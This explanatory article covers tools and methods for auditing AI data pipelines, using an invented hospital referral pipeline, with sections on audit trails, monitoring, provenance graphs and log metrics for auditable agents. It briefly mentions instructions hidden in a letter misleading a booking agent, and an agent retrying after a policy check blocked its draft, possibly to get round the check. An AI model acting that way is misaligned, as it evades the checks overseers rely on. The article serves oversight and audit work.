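# Audit Tools for Monitoring and Documenting AI Behaviour Across a Data Pipeline: How They Work and What Remains Unsolved

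## What an audit of an AI data pipeline is, and what its tools must do

A data pipeline is a sequence of steps that collect, clean, transform and use data. Hospitals, banks and technology companies run such pipelines, and AI models increasingly carry out some of the steps. In an audit of an AI data pipeline, auditors reconstruct what the system did and judge it against a stated rule or standard. The rule may concern privacy, fairness, accuracy or, as in the hospital described below, how long a patient may wait. Audit tools are the software and record-keeping methods that make this possible.

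*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. To reach a verdict, the auditor needs a criterion precise enough to check, as well as evidence. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and argued that its false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) concludes from this dispute that two audits of the same data can reach opposite verdicts when nobody has fixed the criterion.

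### Training pipelines and processing pipelines

Some pipelines exist to produce a trained model. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual steps for a large language model, which learns to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Developers acquire raw material, remove duplicates, filter out poor or harmful content, select subsets and mix the sources in chosen proportions. Many also add synthetic data, which another model has generated. Each step can shape the finished model in ways that are hard to see from outside. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of automated filters that flag legitimate text in African American English and drop it from the training set. Testing the finished model may reveal that it handles the dialect badly, but only a record of the filtering would show why.

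A processing pipeline uses an existing model to produce more data, such as a table, a ranking or a decision. Zhou and colleagues describe language models that clean, combine and analyse records, for instance by converting dates in a dozen formats into one, which used to require hand-written scripts. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (2025) formally defines a pipeline as a sequence of operators, o(1) → o(2) → … → o(k), in which each operator transforms the output of the one before. Ordinary code runs some operators, and a language model runs others by following a plain-language instruction such as "list every diagnosis in this letter". The paper also describes an optimiser that may swap one model for another, split a step into several or merge several into one to find a cheaper or more accurate version. Because the pipeline that runs may differ from the one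 somebody wrote, an auditor needs a record of the one that ran.

Such steps are now an ordinary product feature. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) describes functions in the Snowflake database that call a language model from inside a normal query, for example to classify a comment or extract a name. At any given time, the model behind each function is fixed and runs at temperature zero, a setting that removes random choice, so the same input should in principle give the same output. But if Snowflake later changes the model, an auditor who reruns last year's query may get a different answer.

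### A hospital where the two kinds meet

Consider an invented hospital that receives 10,000 referral letters a month from family doctors. It handles them in five steps:

1. Software turns the scanned letters into text.
2. A program removes duplicates.
3. A language model extracts the diagnoses into a table, with one row for each letter.
4. A classifier, which is a model that sorts items into categories, ranks each row by urgency. The hospital trained it on past rows.
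5. An agent, meaning a language model that acts in several steps by calling software tools, books the appointments.

This is a processing pipeline, but step 4 depends on a training pipeline. The past rows came partly from step 3, so one model's output became another model's training data, and any recurring mistake in extraction can pass into the ranking.

Medical records in general are changing in the same way. According to *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), collections that once held only human observations increasingly include AI-written text. Researchers in other fields have seen models lose variety and accuracy when trained repeatedly on model output, an effect they call model collapse. How much this should worry the hospital depends on what it does with its older data. The review *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* cites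 experiments by Kazdan and colleagues (2025) in which models reliably collapsed when each round replaced real data with synthetic data, but performance could remain stable when synthetic data was added to the real data instead. An auditor would therefore want to know what share of the training rows a model wrote, and whether the hospital kept the rows that staff typed by hand.

Model-written text can also cause problems without any retraining. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Gurgenci (2026) gave seven language models hospital records that already contained model-written summaries and had them write an account of the patient's stay. The accounts were modestly but consistently worse than when the records held copied or templated text of the same length, so extra length alone cannot explain the drop.

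A feedback loop can also form when a model's predictions affect patients' outcomes, which then become training data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival. Because the prediction is below 10%, doctors withhold a machine that oxygenates the blood, and the patient dies. When the developers retrain the model, that death counts as further evidence that such patients do not survive. The hospital's classifier could have a milder version of this problem. If its past rankings are used as the correct answers for training the next version, a type of patient it has always ranked too low will stay low.

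### Auditing, monitoring, documentation and observability

People who run AI systems use these four words loosely, and the activities overlap. The clearest way to separate them is by what someone wants to find out.

An operator who monitors the hospital's pipeline wants to know whether it is working. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, made after a system goes into use. Its six categories of monitoring include whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure gives consistent service and whether it follows the relevant regulations. Most monitoring uses totals and averages, though, and an average can look good while individual patients come to harm. If step 3 gets 99.5% of letters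 right, 50 patients a month still end up with a wrong row.

Observability is the property that lets an engineer find out why a fault is happening from the data a system emits. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project for collecting such data, describes three types: logs, which are timestamped messages; metrics, which are numbers summarised over a period; and traces, which follow one request through the whole system in timed steps called spans. *Traccia* (2026) treats observability as the foundation of AI governance, which seems too strong. A trace may show that the agent called the hospital's calendar at 09:14 and received an error, but it will not normally show who approved the agent for use or what waiting time the hospital had promised.

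Documentation is a written description of what a dataset or model is and what its makers intended, usually made at one point in time. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, regard such documents as snapshots that are useful for disclosure but do not record later changes. If the hospital retrained the classifier in April, a description from January is little help with a booking from June.

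An auditor asks whether what happened broke a rule and who was responsible. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) therefore separates offline auditing from runtime monitoring, during which an operator can still intervene. Vadlamani and colleagues instead treat auditing as the statistical problem of continuously monitoring whether a system stays within set limits. In practice both are needed, since a system can change soon after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend automated monitoring between the deeper periodic reviews.

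A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a verdict. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Even if nobody at the hospital can explain why the language model left out a diagnosis, an auditor can still establish that it did so, on which date, in which version and under whose approval.

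### One late appointment and its possible causes

Suppose the hospital must give urgent patients an appointment within two weeks, but one urgent patient waits eight weeks and an auditor asks why. Each step could have caused the delay in at least one way, and the auditor needs different evidence to check each possible cause.

| Step | What may have gone wrong | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
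| 1. Scan to text | The software missed a handwritten "urgent" in the margin | The original scan, the text made from it and the software version |
| 2. Duplicates | The program deleted the letter because it resembled an earlier, routine one about the same patient | The deleted letter, the letter it matched, the similarity score and the cut-off then in force |
| 3. Extraction | The language model left out the diagnosis, or turned "suspected" into "excluded" | The exact text and instructions the model received, its version and settings, and its output |
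| 4. Ranking | The classifier ranked a correct row too low | The row as the classifier received it, the score, the classifier version and the rows used to train it |
| 5. Booking | The agent chose the wrong clinic, or gave up after a calendar error | Every call the agent made, every reply, and the appointments free at that moment |

Evidence from a single step can mislead an auditor. If the language model left out the diagnosis, the classifier may have ranked the row properly on the information it had, but an auditor who looked only at step 4 would see the low score and blame the classifier. The fault may also lie between steps, for example when letters wait three weeks in a queue after a server failure. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that failures can come from data collection or from the way subsystems fit together, even when nothing is wrong with the model. The cause may also not be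 technical. The clinic may have had no free appointments, or a member of staff may have moved the booking by hand.

Small error rates add up across the steps. If each of the five steps handles 99% of letters correctly, and the errors are independent, then 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, of letters pass through without an error. Roughly 490 letters a month would have at least one error. Most of these errors would do no harm, which makes the few harmful ones harder to notice.

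Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which a health system uses an assistant to draft visit notes and later finds a cluster of delayed follow-ups. Investigators need to know which version of the assistant was active, what instructions it ran on, how often clinicians accepted its drafts almost unchanged, and who approved extending it to more clinics. They say that in many current deployments, these details are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

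### What internal and external auditors can see

Whether an auditor can obtain all this depends a good deal on who employs them. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Internal teams typically have white-box access, which includes the training data and the inside of the model. Trusted third-party auditors get grey-box access, which includes some documents and some tests under controlled conditions. Outside researchers and ordinary users have black-box access, which lets them supply inputs and see outputs. Regulators' access falls somewhere between grey-box and white-box.

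Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that professional standards expect internal auditors to have unrestricted access to data, records, systems and staff. They sort the information into four types, which also apply easily to the hospital. Structural information includes the policy on who may approve a new model. Procedural information describes how duplicate removal is supposed to work. Operational information comes from incident reports and interviews with booking staff, and technical information comes from logs and code. Policies and procedures show what the hospital intended, so an audit of the late appointment would rely mostly on operational and technical information.

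Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations rarely publish the results. External auditors have less access to information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, points out that those who question a system can often get detailed information only if those who answer for it cooperate. The patient's family, for instance, knows the dates of the letter and the appointment but not what happened in between, unless the hospital chooses to share more or the law compels it to.

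Even the hospital's own auditors, with full access to its logs, could have only black-box access to the language model at step 3 if it came from another company. The hospital is then the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the other company is the provider, which developed the model. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model, one of the most capable available, is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

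### What the tools must do

The late appointment shows roughly what audit tools have to do. Ojewale and colleagues propose structuring this work around an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events and decisions that others can examine later. Their design has three layers, called capture, store and use. Six functions follow.

The tools must first record what each step does as it happens, because nobody can reliably recover a deleted letter or a calendar's reply months later. They should also record human decisions, such as the approval of a new classifier. Next, the tools must link the records. They need one identifier for the letter at every stage, from scan to text, row, score and booking, and further identifiers that tie each event to a version of the model and of the data. Without these links, the auditor cannot find the same patient across the five sets of records. Finally, the tools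 must preserve the records for as long as auditors might need them, in a form that makes later changes detectable.

The remaining functions serve the person who reads the trail. The hospital produces up to 50,000 records a month, at one record per letter per step, so the auditor must be able to search by patient, date or model version and sort the results. The auditor must also be able to verify that nobody has altered or removed entries since the system wrote them. Finally, the tools must report by exporting the relevant part of the trail, so that a regulator or court can check it without access to the rest.

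These functions sometimes conflict. Recording everything at the hospital would create a second store of confidential medical letters that could also leak. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the audit trail hold redacted summaries and hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data, and point to fuller logs under stricter access rules. This protects patients, but the auditor then depends on whoever controls the fuller logs.

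As Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. Better engineering will not remove this limit. The auditor might learn that the diagnosis was missing from the row before the classifier ranked the patient low. To find out whether the omission caused the low ranking, someone would have to put the diagnosis back and rerun the same version of the classifier.

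## What auditors and operators say existing tools lack

Companies, governments, charities and researchers offer several hundred tools for auditing AI systems. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a talk at a 2025 workshop, compares them with what 35 practitioners said they needed. The speaker argues that the tools focus too narrowly on evaluation, meaning tests of how a model behaves, and give much less help with discovering harms, communicating results or pressing for a remedy.

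The researchers behind this work interviewed journalists, government auditors, civil society groups and companies' own staff. In 2022 and 2023 they also collected tools from the interviewees, academic papers, news reports and web searches, and sorted them by the stage of an audit at which someone would use them. The final version of their study counts 435 tools, where earlier versions counted 390. The final figures for the seven stages are:

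| Stage of the audit | What the tools help an auditor do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Learn which systems are in use and whom they may harm | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Choose the principles and rules to audit against | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Examine a model or its data through a channel that the operator controls | 13 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence independently of the operator | 43 |
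| Performance analysis | Measure and explain what a model does | 126 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Campaign for a remedy | 14 |

Standards and performance analysis together account for 320 tools (about 74%), but the researchers used the word "tool" broadly. About 75 of the entries under standards are statements of principle, and only 8% of the tools in that group include code or data. A statement of principle might help the hospital decide its duties to an urgent patient, but it could not retrieve the patient's letter.

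The imbalance may be even greater than these figures show, because the researchers searched harder for tools in categories where they had found few, such as discovering harms, than in crowded ones. But they searched in English and counted only publicly listed tools. Their count would leave out a bank's private system for tracing its own data, for example, so the study is a better guide to what an outside auditor can find than to everything that exists.

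### Why practitioners still build their own tools

Many interviewees said they had trouble getting evidence. Some companies let outsiders query their systems through an API, a channel for one program to request data from another. But the company decides what to release, and interviewees said companies often left out how they had sampled the data, where the data came from or which version of the model was running. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's language model reports that the model extracts 99.5% of diagnoses correctly. If the supplier tested only typed letters, an auditor learns little about the model's accuracy on handwritten ones. And if the supplier does not name the version, the auditor cannot tell whether the figure applies to the model that read the late patient's letter.

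Access can also end abruptly. One interviewee said that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for their APIs, at prices that made some audits unaffordable. Outside auditors therefore often write scrapers, programs that automatically collect information from web pages. One journalist said that existing templates almost always need adapting, and that the finished scrapers keep breaking and take a lot of work to maintain. Scraping can also expose auditors to legal threats from the company they are examining.

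The same journalist disagreed that inside access was the answer, arguing that the view from inside a company can be narrow and that outputs deserve more attention because they are what affects people. Examining outputs works well for a social media platform, where millions of people can see them, but it would work less well at the hospital, where outsiders see little more than the appointment date.

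Once auditors have the data, they still have to make sense of it. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant, whether it made sense to join them and what to measure. Yet the researchers found no tool designed to help auditors manage or process data. This may be the most important gap the study found for data pipelines, because auditing them depends heavily on matching records across the steps.

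Interviewees also had doubts about the categories that already had many tools. Some found checklists too vague to act on, and others thought they focused too much on fairness at the expense of privacy or explainability. SHAP was the most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub. It uses game theory to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Critics cited by the researchers argue that these scores are easy to misuse and may be a poor basis for judging whether a decision was fair. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* adds that many evaluation tools work in only one language and ignore the setting in which the model is used. The speaker's team built tests in six languages and found that language models performed unevenly across them.

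Given these problems, many auditors preferred to write their own tools. One, who worked inside a company, said that open-source tools were not designed for a pipeline that processes data on millions of people every day. The same auditor said that a team has more influence over what the company does with test results if it controls the testing infrastructure. This leaves many separate tools that few others can inspect and that the auditors must maintain, even if building them is sensible for each team. One interviewee suggested putting expiry dates on tools so that nobody relies on an outdated one.

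The shortage of tools is most severe after testing. Both tools for audit communication draw charts of datasets, and the researchers found no public registry of audit reports. Some interviewees said the organisations they had audited blocked publication or restricted the audit's scope. In an earlier survey, more than 65% of AI auditors said an unmet need was a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found similar weaknesses in audits, which tended to lack external reporting, robust involvement of the people affected and any measure of success. Better software could make audit reports easier to read, but a reluctant company may still not act on them.

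### What has appeared since the count

Developers have worked on some of these gaps since 2023. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a system that lets ordinary users investigate, discuss and report harms or biases in image generators. In a three-week study, 45 users tried it on Stable Diffusion, an open-source generator. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) studies how to help users and affected people audit systems that make predictions about people, even if they have no AI expertise. At the hospital, patients and booking staff might notice a pattern of late appointments long before an engineer did, and they could report it without knowing which step had caused it.

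Interviewees in the tool study complained that regulators adopted the language of audits without saying what auditors should measure. Since October 2026, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has listed a dataset that links duties under the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect. Each entry also gives the duty's legal source, its deadline and the roles it applies to. This could save auditors a lot of work translating the law into evidence to look for, but the dataset is an early release from an independent project, and its list of expected evidence does not bind regulators.

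The OECD catalogue also includes GovLLM, an open-source framework added in June 2026. It uses a panel of small language models to judge each response of a larger system against a set of rules. Its developers treat compliance as something to measure continuously while the system runs. Continuous measurement is closer to what a pipeline operator needs than a yearly checklist is, but an auditor would have to know how often the judging models are wrong.

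New tools of familiar kinds also still appear. One catalogue entry from November 2026 is a beginner's program that compares approval rates between groups in a spreadsheet. A few entries are not enough to show whether the overall balance has changed, and being listed in a catalogue does not show that a tool works.

### What operators told NIST about monitoring

The tool study mostly took the auditor's side of the table. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, gives more room to the organisations that build and run AI systems. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts, as well as specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six categories of monitoring. Applied to the hospital,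 the categories would look roughly like this:

| Category | What Rao and colleagues mean by it | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Does the language model still extract the right diagnoses? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Are letters waiting in a queue after a server failure? |
| Human factors | Whether people find the system transparent and its outputs good | Do staff notice and correct a wrong ranking? |
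| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | Could instructions hidden in a letter mislead the booking agent? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Do urgent patients get an appointment within two weeks? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system has wide effects on people's welfare | Do some groups of patients consistently wait longer? |

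Compliance and operational monitoring received relatively little attention in both the workshops and the papers. That matters for audits, which depend on clear rules and often on infrastructure logs. When participants discussed compliance, they mainly wondered what to check. They were clearer about what to check for functionality and wanted better methods, such as ways to detect drift, a change over time in the data or in how the data relates to the right answer.

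Some barriers came up in every category. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and one remarked that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Verma and colleagues also list the lack of standardised tools and metrics as an obstacle to auditing AI. A universal standard would be hard to write because the right measure depends on the use. For example, the number of days from letter to appointment matters to a hospital but not to a bank. Participants also reported that teams calculate their metrics differently, which makes it difficult to build one monitoring platform for all of them. Even after a tool raises an alarm, staff may have no plan for responding.

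Information about AI systems is also scattered among companies that have little reason to share it. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how customers use it, and those customers may know little about the data and components behind it. Employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, which leaves their employer with no record. Public databases of AI incidents provide only some of the missing information, because each applies its own criteria and many entries depend on news coverage. A patient's eight-week wait for an appointment is unlikely to make the news, so another hospital using the same model might never hear of the fault that caused it.

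Suppliers release new features faster than some operators can check them against their own policies, and documentation falls behind. Participants also doubted that human reviewers could keep up as a system gained users. They asked how human checks should work alongside a language model that judges another model's output, but the report does not settle the question.

The time needed for human review is easy to underestimate. If a hospital clerk took two minutes to compare each letter with its row, checking all 10,000 would take about 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees. A random sample of 300 would take ten hours, but at the 0.5% error rate assumed earlier, the clerk would expect to find only one or two wrong rows, too few to learn much about what causes the errors. Participants also mentioned computing costs, especially for agents that work through long tasks.

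Participants also said it was hard to hire experts and to train existing employees to oversee monitoring. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could develop blind spots and become overconfident. A tool does not remove this problem, because someone still has to decide what it should measure and recognise when reassuring results are incomplete.

Even an organisation that can afford to monitor may choose not to. Participants said suppliers will not build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that competition rewards speed. Companies also gain little from reporting their own incidents and may want to keep the details secret. Internal procedures can also cause delays. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from full ethical review.

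Some participants mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be. This may also help explain the imbalance in the tool study. A developer can build a fairness test with a public dataset and a model, but building a tool for discovering harms requires contact with the people who suffer them.

### How much weight these accounts can bear

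Both studies collect opinions, and neither tested the tools on a pipeline with known faults to see which ones they caught, so the number of people who mention a problem does not measure how serious it is. People who agree to an interview or attend a workshop on monitoring probably care more about it than the average operator. Most of NIST's quotations come from notes and are only nearly verbatim, and its participants are anonymous, which makes it hard to tell a supplier's complaint from a customer's.

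The studies also share an author, so they are not fully independent. Still, outside journalists and system operators have different interests, and both groups complained of missing standards, hidden information and expensive upkeep. Reports of problems people have dealt with directly, such as a journalist repeatedly repairing the same scraper, deserve more trust than requests for something new, such as a central archive of audit data, because the people asking cannot know whether it would help.

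Neither study can establish how common a particular gap is in working systems. To measure that, researchers would have to inspect a representative sample of pipelines and try to reconstruct decisions from their records.

### Few audits examine how the parts work together

Existing tools also leave a gap in auditing system integration, meaning how components, whole systems and the people responsible for them work together. This gap is easy to miss when people discuss one tool or one model at a time. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits of this kind, and they begin with aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators reported that the main causes included Boeing's update of the control software without adequate review and a lack of pilot training to counter the resulting errors.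 Aviation audits normally require tests at the same level as the possible fault, so a possible fault in the whole system requires a test of the whole system.

AI auditors seldom work this way, though the exact share is unknown. For their review, Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 and added papers from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 documents. After they removed 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers, 2,791 remained, of which only 58 (about 2%) met their criteria. This percentage doesn't measure the share of audits, because the search also returned papers that merely used AI to audit something else and could not find audits that companies kept private. A count by Rismani and colleagues, cited in the review, shows the imbalance more clearly, with more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeting the model and 3% targeting the full system.

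In 38 of the 58 documents, the authors proposed or described an audit approach instead of applying an existing one, so not all 58 are completed audits. Healthcare was the most common field, with 20 documents, which suggests the hospital would have more examples to draw on than most organisations.

Davis and colleagues distinguish three places where integration can fail. Components within one AI system may not fit together, as when a change in data format introduces errors before the data reaches a model. A system may also fit badly into its surroundings, for instance if doctors misread its recommendations. Finally, one AI system may pass unsuitable material to another. In their example, which closely resembles steps 3 and 4 at the hospital, a commercial language model summarises patient records and a separate model uses the summaries to predict risk.

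Separate tests can miss such a fault. Suppose the hospital's language model starts to write "?cancer" where earlier rows had "suspected cancer". A doctor who checks the extraction would accept both, and the classifier may pass its own test if that test uses older rows with the full phrase. Someone has to run new letters through both steps to discover that the classifier ignores the abbreviation and ranks those patients too low.

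Even the audits in the review often measured the wrong thing for this purpose. Technical performance appeared in 40 of the 58 documents, frequently as the accuracy of a model, which some authors presented as the performance of the whole system. Far fewer documents covered qualities specific to integration. Six covered compatibility, such as whether software versions match. Five covered completeness, which includes whether the data reaching a model has all the links it needs, and four covered oversight, meaning who has the authority to make or overrule a decision. For the hospital, oversight would include whether booking staff may move a patient up the list when they disagree with the classifier.

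When one company's system feeds another's, auditors usually assess the two separately because the buyer often has only black-box access. Davis and colleagues cite an ethics audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. This dependence on suppliers limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

Responsibility for the audit itself can be just as unclear. Nearly two-thirds of the documents divide the work among several roles, often without specifying who leads it or answers for the result. At the hospital, the supplier might test the language model while hospital staff test the classifier, with nobody assigned to check the rows that pass between the two systems.

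## What a record must contain before a rule can be checked

Suppose the hospital puts one auditor in charge of the whole pipeline, and the auditor starts with the rule that a booking clerk must approve any appointment that makes an urgent patient wait more than two weeks. The log shows that the agent booked the patient eight weeks ahead but has no field for approvals. The auditor cannot tell whether the hospital broke the rule, and more entries in the same format would not help.

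Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record needs before an auditor can judge an agent's action. They work backwards from the verdict, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with a stated rule or violated it, r is whoever was responsible, and σ is the guarantee that the record is sound. A complete verdict on the late appointment might be that the agent booked a date eight weeks away (s) after two calendar errors (c), that it broke the approval rule because no clerk had agreed (ν), that it was acting for the appointments office (r), and that digital signatures protect the log (σ). The auditor can fill in each part only if the record meets a matching condition.

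### Five conditions and their metrics

The table lists the conditions and their main metrics, with invented figures for one morning's work by the booking agent.

| Condition | What the auditor must establish | Metric | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Action coverage: share of relevant actions that appear in the log | 36 of 40 = 0.9 |
| | | Record fidelity: average share of the needed fields that each logged action keeps | 3 of 5 = 0.6 |
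| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the log identifies | 18 of 20 = 0.9 |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Share of rules that the log can decide | At most 6 of 10 = 0.6 |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility | 20 of 40 = 0.5 |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is sound | Level from 0 to 3 | 1 |

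Action recoverability needs two metrics because a log can lose whole events or only details. To reconstruct a booking, the auditor might need five fields: the patient, the tool the agent called, the values it passed, the reply and the time. The 36 logged actions keep three of these on average, so 108 of the 200 needed fields survive, or 54%. The coverage figure of 0.9 does not reflect the details missing from logged actions. Nian and colleagues point out that a log could have perfect coverage and near-zero fidelity if every entry recorded only that the agent had called some tool.

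Lifecycle coverage concerns phases such as a first attempt, a retry or an approval. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent tried again with different content and that a person approved the second version. Without those phases, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the check. A second metric, gap burden, adds up the length of the missing phases, since a phase coverage of 0.9 could mean that the log lacks one step or a thousand. If the log contains no approval phase, the auditor may not know whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. The paper leaves this problem open but suggests that systems may have to log the start and end of each phase explicitly.

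To establish responsibility, the auditor needs the whole chain from the component that carried out the action back to the person or office that started the task. Logs often record only the last steps, so the hospital might know that the agent called the calendar but not who told it to clear the backlog that morning. At integrity level 0, someone can edit entries without detection. Higher levels add append-only storage, then linked entries, and finally signed entries at level 3. The other metrics depend on integrity, because good scores on them mean little if someone may have rewritten the log.

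Nian and colleagues call a run auditable for a given set of rules if seven of these metrics meet thresholds that the deployer has set. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so a hospital could declare its agent auditable at a fidelity of 0.6 without contradicting the definition.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The paper's main formal result gives a condition under which a rule cannot be decided from a record. Let π be a rule that a program could check, F(π) the set of fields needed to decide it, and S(π) the steps whose records could help. For the approval rule, S(π) would include the booking and any approval step. If at least one field in F(π) is missing from the record of every step in S(π), the rule is undecidable from that record.

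To decide the rule, an auditor must be able to find every needed field somewhere in the relevant records, so F(π) must be a subset of the union of the fields recovered from the steps in S(π). If a needed field is missing from every step, it is also missing from the union, and the auditor cannot decide the rule no matter how many events were logged.

At the hospital, four of the ten rules need the approval field, which the log never stores. So at most six rules can be checked, a share of 0.6. The true share could be lower, because some of the six may need other missing fields or depend on one of the four unlogged actions.

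The paper acknowledges that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from what "needed" means. In practice, though, it means that the engineer who designs the log format decides, perhaps without realising it, which rules anyone can check later.

The proposition is also a little too strict for rules with several parts. Suppose a rule requires an appointment within two weeks and a clerk's approval. If the appointment is eight weeks away, the hospital has broken the rule whatever the clerk did. The auditor needs the approval field to establish compliance, but can establish this violation without it. An older method, from Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, handles such cases better because it treats each elementary fact in a log as true, false or unknown. In logic of this kind, a statement that joins two facts with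 "and" is false if either fact is false, even if the other is unknown. The hospital's ceiling of 0.6 therefore holds only if the verdicts on the four rules depend on the approval.

### The late booking as a provenance graph

The five conditions describe what a record should make possible but do not set a format. To link records, many systems build on *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. *PROV-DM* defines provenance as a record of who and what had a part in making, shaping or delivering a piece of data or an object.

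The PROV model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a letter or a row in a table. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. PROV uses "agent" more broadly than the rest of AI does, so a clerk, a hospital department and a running program can all be agents.

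Seven core relations connect these types. Each arrow in the table points from a later thing back to what it came from or to whoever was responsible for it.

| Relation | In the late booking |
|---|---|
| WasGeneratedBy | Appointment → booking; urgency score → ranking; row → extraction |
| Used | Booking → urgency score; ranking → row; extraction → text of the letter |
| WasInformedBy | Booking → ranking; ranking → extraction |
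| WasDerivedFrom | Row → text of the letter |
| WasAttributedTo | Row → language model |
| WasAssociatedWith | Booking → booking agent |
| ActedOnBehalfOf | Booking agent → appointments office |

The auditor can follow the arrows back from the appointment through the booking, the score, the ranking and the row to the text of the letter. The last two relations lead to the appointments office. PROV also lets the hospital attach a plan, such as version 3 of its booking procedure, to the association between the booking and the agent, so the auditor can compare what the agent did with what the hospital intended.

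The graph can show that an activity used an input, but this does not prove that the input influenced the output. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but nobody would normally say that the picture derives from it. Similarly, the classifier may receive a row containing "?cancer" and ignore the abbreviation. PROV does not specify how to establish a derivation, so whoever writes the record has to find another way to establish it.

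*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to trace how language-model agents work, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from the evidence that supports it. It notes that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. If the row wrongly stated that a doctor had ruled out cancer, the error could explain the long wait without justifying it.

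PROV helps mostly with actions, context and responsibility. The core model has no place to record whether a rule was followed, and it does not protect the record from changes. It also lets each organisation choose the level of detail, so the hospital could produce a valid graph that leaves out the clerk's approval.

### What existing approaches cover

Nian and colleagues checked earlier work on agents and audits against their five conditions and found that no approach met all of them. The main groups of approaches fail different conditions.

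| Approach | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks for agents | Some record of actions, and safety judgements by a language model | Records good enough for an audit, the full run, protection of the evidence |
| Tools that block actions while an agent runs | Some rule checking, and a temporary record of actions | Lasting records, the full run, chains of responsibility, protection of the evidence |
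| Observability tools | Detailed traces of individual steps | Chains of responsibility, protection of the evidence |
| Frameworks for auditing companies and models | In one case, a full map of who is responsible for what | Agents' actions while running, protection of the evidence |
| Signed tokens that delegate authority to an agent | Rules and responsibility at the moment of authorisation | The rest of the run |
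| The audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues | Strong protection of the evidence, and named actors | An agent's tool calls, retries and handovers; automatic rule checking |

Evidence integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected conditions. Only two of the approaches protected their records cryptographically or made changes detectable. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-evident traces among the 71 works they reviewed. They found these works by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some systems.

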